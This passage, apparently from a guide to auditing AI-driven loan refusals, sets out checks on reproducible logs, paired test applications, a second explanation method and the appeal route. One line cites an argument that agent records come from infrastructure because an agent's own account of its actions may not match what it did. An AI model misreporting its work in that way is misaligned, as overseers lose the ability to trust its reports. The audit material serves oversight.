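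2. **Logs that allow someone to reproduce an explanation.** The auditor should pick at least 50 letters at random and regenerate their reasons from the logged inputs, model version and settings. A failure needs an explanation from the lender. A success shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the letter, so the logs should also include runs that the lender did not use. Lima and colleagues want records to begin with the decision to build the system, since many of the important choices come before there is a model to log. For AI agents, *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that the records should come from the surrounding infrastructure as events happen and never from the agent's own account of what it did.

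3. **Outside access.** The auditor should be able to submit invented applications, including pairs that differ only in a protected characteristic, and compare results across groups using independent data. Access to the code and training data is better still, but Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a large system properly takes considerable staff and money. An auditor with full access and two days to use it may learn less than one who can run 10,000 queries.

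4. **Comparison with a second method.** The auditor should choose this method, not the lender. Disagreement does not prove dishonesty, because the two methods may answer different questions. It does identify cases to investigate, especially if the lender's method consistently leaves out an input that the other ranks highly.

5. **A working route of appeal.** The auditor should find out how many people appealed, how long they waited and how many decisions the lender reversed. The reviewer needs the power to overrule the model and should not be the person who approved the original refusal. A low number of reversals could mean that the model is accurate or that appeals are a formality. To find out which, the auditor can arrange a test application in which the recorded debt is 12,000 but the attached bank statement shows 5,000, and then appeal the refusal. If the reviewer upholds it without opening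 the statement, the lender does not have a working appeal process, whatever its letters promise.
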